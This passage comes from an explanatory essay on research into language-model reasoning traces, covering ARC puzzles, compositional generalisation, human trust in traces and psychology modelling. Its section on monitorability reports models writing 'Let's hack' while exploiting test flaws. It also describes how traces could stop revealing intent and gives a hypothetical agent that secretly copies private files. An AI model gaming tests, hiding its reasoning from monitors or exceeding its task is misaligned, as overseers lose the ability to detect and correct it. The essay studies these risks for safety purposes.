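A model can also find a rule that fits every example but isn't the one a person would see. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) looked for such rules using ConceptARC, a set of 480 simple ARC-like grid puzzles involving basic ideas such as inside and outside, or top and bottom. They asked o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 for both the finished grid and the rule behind it.

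One puzzle required removing the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the numbers that stood for their colours, and removing the first two. This worked on all the examples but gave the wrong grid on the test. Another puzzle required picking out the middle colour. Claude proposed listing the numbers that appeared least often and taking the second smallest, which happened to give the right answer.

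When o3 received the puzzles as text and could run programs, it produced the right grid about 76 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for people. But about 27 percent of its right grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with about 7 percent of people's right grids.

The comparison isn't quite fair to the models, because they received grids of numbers while people saw coloured pictures, so only the models could be misled by the numbers. Beger and colleagues also couldn't classify about 19 percent of the rules that people gave for right answers. And the rule a model wrote may not be the one it used. The rules matched the grids in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers examined, but a model could have produced a grid in another way and then written a rule to fit it.

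When the models were given the puzzles as pictures, the scores were misleading in the opposite direction. o3 found the intended rule for 40 percent of the puzzles but drew the right grid for only 29 percent, because it often found the rule but applied it incorrectly.

Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026), in *ConceptARC at Scale*, tested newer models on 1,600 new puzzles, each with ten test grids. A rule that worked on one grid by luck would probably fail on some of the others. The best of them, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93 percent of the puzzles but all ten in only 23 percent. It is a mid-sized open-weight model, so these figures don't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

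Even for Qwen, the gap doesn't prove that it had the wrong rules. A solver that always knew the right rule and drew 95 percent of the grids correctly would still get all ten right for only 60 percent of the puzzles. There is also some evidence that the model recognised what puzzles had in common. Mondorf and colleagues compared its internal activity on different puzzles and found that puzzles with the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, tended to produce similar activity. In random comparisons, a puzzle with the same operation produced more similar activity than one with a different operation 73 percent of the time, against 50 percent by chance. Matching the puzzles for visual appearance lowered this only to 72 percent. They didn't test whether the model uses this similarity to solve the puzzles.

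### New combinations of familiar steps

It is hard to say which problems are new to a commercial model, because nobody knows exactly what it has seen in training. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, avoided this uncertainty by training small networks from scratch on strings of letters. One operation replaces every letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet, so AB becomes NO. The other moves the first letter to the end, so AB becomes BA. Each problem applies two operations in a row, and the trace records the result of the first operation.

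The networks gave a perfect trace and answer every time on combinations they had practised, but only 0.01 percent of the time on a new combination of the same two operations. For example, some networks had practised every combination except moving the first letter to the end twice. On that combination, they always wrote the correct intermediate step but almost never the correct answer. They seemed to continue as they would for the most similar combination they had practised.

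In another test, the networks wrote the wrong step and got the right answer. Suppose a network was trained only to change the letters and then reorder them, and now has to reorder them first. For AB, it should write BA and then ON. If it uses the order from training, it writes NO and then ON. The final answer is still right because the order of the two operations doesn't affect the result.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that written reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the range of the training data. They also prove a limit on a model's expected error on new problems:

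R_test ≤ R_train + 2BΔ + B√(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

R_train is the average error on n training examples, B is the largest possible error, and δ is the chance that the limit doesn't hold. Δ measures how different the new problems are from the training problems, from 0 for no difference to 1 for no overlap. The formula limits how badly a model can do, but doesn't predict that it will do badly. When a combination never appears in training, Δ is 1 and the limit is at least 2B, twice the largest possible error. A model could get everything right or everything wrong and still be within that limit, so the evidence for brittleness has to come from the experiments.

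In the blog post *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, Goedecke objects that the experiments don't involve reasoning. He argues that following two fixed operations is computation rather than reasoning, which involves choosing between approaches and sometimes changing course. He also thinks a network with about 600,000 parameters is too small to reason, and he criticizes the researchers for not comparing it with people, who often do badly outside their own field too.

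A later version of the study partly answers the objection about size. It adds networks of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and existing models of 8 and 14 billion parameters that were trained further. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern in all of them. The other two objections still stand. Most adults who can move one letter to the end of a word could presumably do it twice, so people might do well on this task, but that wouldn't show how they compare with models on problems that require choosing a method.

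For unfamiliar problems, a hidden difference matters if it limits where a method works, but the method doesn't have to be human. Tal Linzen, a researcher at New York University and Google, told Quanta Magazine that an AI system should be able to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not anyone calls that reasoning. A human-like method has the practical advantage that people can guess where it will fail. A teacher who has watched a pupil solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks has a fair idea of what will happen with six. That experience is much less help in predicting how a model will do if its success depends on which puzzles appeared in its training data.

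### How traces affect people who read them

People who can't check an answer may look to the trace for reassurance. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps. They recruited people who had finished high school and showed them difficult science and mathematics problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Five groups of 25 people each saw different material alongside the answers.

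| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| R1's full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer, written afterwards | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, and Kambhampati and colleagues repeat this in their position paper. The table doesn't support that conclusion for R1's traces, which raised acceptance of right answers and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. Only the one-sided arguments raised acceptance of both. Each percentage comes from about 100 judgements, so a difference of four points could easily be due to chance.

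People's ratings of the traces are better evidence of misplaced trust. They called R1's trace helpful in 56.5 percent of cases. The published figures imply that when they found the trace helpful, they accepted about 84 percent of the wrong answers and 89 percent of the right ones. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted about 22 percent of the wrong answers and 53 percent of the right ones. A trace that people found helpful therefore did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. But they rated the traces after judging the answers, so some may have called a trace helpful because they already believed the answer.

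People were also poor judges of which text showed how the model had worked. They rated R1's own traces least helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer and the one-sided arguments most helpful, although a different model, DeepSeek-V3, had written those arguments afterwards. Palod and colleagues suspect that traces persuade people because they sound like an expert working through a problem. The experiment can't confirm this, because no group saw traces that were equally informative but sounded less human.

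### Why safety researchers want readable traces

Traces have a different use in detecting misconduct. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, proposes that automated monitors read models' traces and flag suspicious ones. People or other programs could then block the model's action or examine it more closely. Models that exploit a flaw in a test have sometimes written "Let's hack" in their traces, which can reveal their intention before they act.

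The proposal doesn't require a trace to record everything the model does. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a partial record may be enough. A model has to use its trace as working memory for a long series of dependent steps, and it often writes out its plans on easier tasks too. This habit gives much weaker protection, since it can disappear in training, and a harmful act that needs little planning might leave no sign in the trace.

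Even necessary reasoning steps are useful to a monitor only if it can understand them. Korbak and colleagues warn that much more reinforcement learning could make models less likely to use words in their ordinary sense. Training on the trace itself is also risky, because rewarding reasoning that looks acceptable can change the text without changing the behaviour. Developers might also adopt designs that reason in lists of numbers instead of words, which would leave a monitor with no written reasoning to read.

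Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure how well monitors can use a model's reasoning traces, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to release the model. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes having a language model score traces on legibility (how easy they are to follow) and coverage (how much of the reasoning they include). A fluent argument that leaves out the real reason for an action would score well on legibility but badly on coverage.

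Kambhampati and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite for training. They would let developers optimise traces purely for right answers, even if the traces no longer looked like language, because they think readable traces give users false confidence and can make models less accurate. Losing readable traces would matter little where answers can be checked reliably and a wrong answer is the only danger. But checking the answer may not reveal how the model got it or what else it did. A model asked to repair a program might do so correctly and also copy private files, and a test of the repaired program wouldn't detect the copying.

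Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that training specifically for useful traces made several models easier to monitor, including some whose traces had become less informative. It is unclear whether the improvement would last through further training or hold up if a model tried to evade the monitor.

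### Training a model to explain people's choices

In cognitive science, resemblance to people can be the goal itself. In *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model for predicting what people would choose. One problem offered a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90 percent chance of $25 and a 10 percent chance of $92. The gamble pays $31.70 on average (0.9 × 25 + 0.1 × 92), but some people prefer the certain $27.

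The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen, wrote a trace about how people might decide and then predicted the share who would choose each option. Its main reward was

R = 1 − |o − p|

where o is the predicted share for the second option and p is the actual share. If 71 percent of people took the gamble and the model predicted 60 percent, it would earn 0.89. It could earn up to another 0.5 for using the right format. The researchers trained it with a version of GRPO on 13,102 problems and tested it on 1,462 others.

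After training, the model's predictions were typically about 12 percentage points off. Two versions trained to predict without writing out an explanation did equally well, within the margin of error, so the explanations didn't make this model more accurate than direct training did. The remaining question is whether psychologists can learn anything about people from the explanations that they can't learn from the predictions.

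Some evidence suggests that the traces at least reflect the data. They were mostly about average payoffs and people's dislike of risk. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the human choices with artificial ones that always favoured the higher average payoff, the traces shifted towards calculating averages. Dislike of risk still came up occasionally, although it played no part in the artificial choices. The researchers suggest this may be because the prompt still described the choices as human. If so, part of an explanation can come from the model's assumptions about people, without support from the choices being explained.

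The reward is also the same for different explanations that predict the same shares. Suppose 71 percent of people take a gamble. Perhaps 71 percent always go by the average payoff and the rest always avoid risk, or perhaps everyone is torn between the two and would take the gamble 71 percent of the time. A model that gave either explanation and predicted 71 percent would get the full reward. To tell the explanations apart, psychologists would need to give the same people the problem repeatedly, or look at individual choices across many problems.

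Zhu and colleagues compare the training to learning to reason like a psychologist. This is more accurate than saying that the model learned to reason like the people who made the choices. The model had presumably read about loss aversion and other theories before this training, and it applies them to people's choices from the outside, much as Nisbett and Wilson's observers could explain the behaviour of people they had only read about. The researchers doubt that this method would have discovered prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of risky choice, if the model had never read about it.

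They also suggest that psychologists should pay more attention to rational explanations, because the traces often mention average payoffs. That inference is weak, since an idea can appear often in the traces without contributing much to the model's predictions, let alone to people's choices. A stronger test would use an explanation from the traces to predict something the model was never rewarded for predicting. For example, if people calculate average payoffs, they should take longer to choose when the multiplication is harder, even if the amounts at stake are nearly the same.
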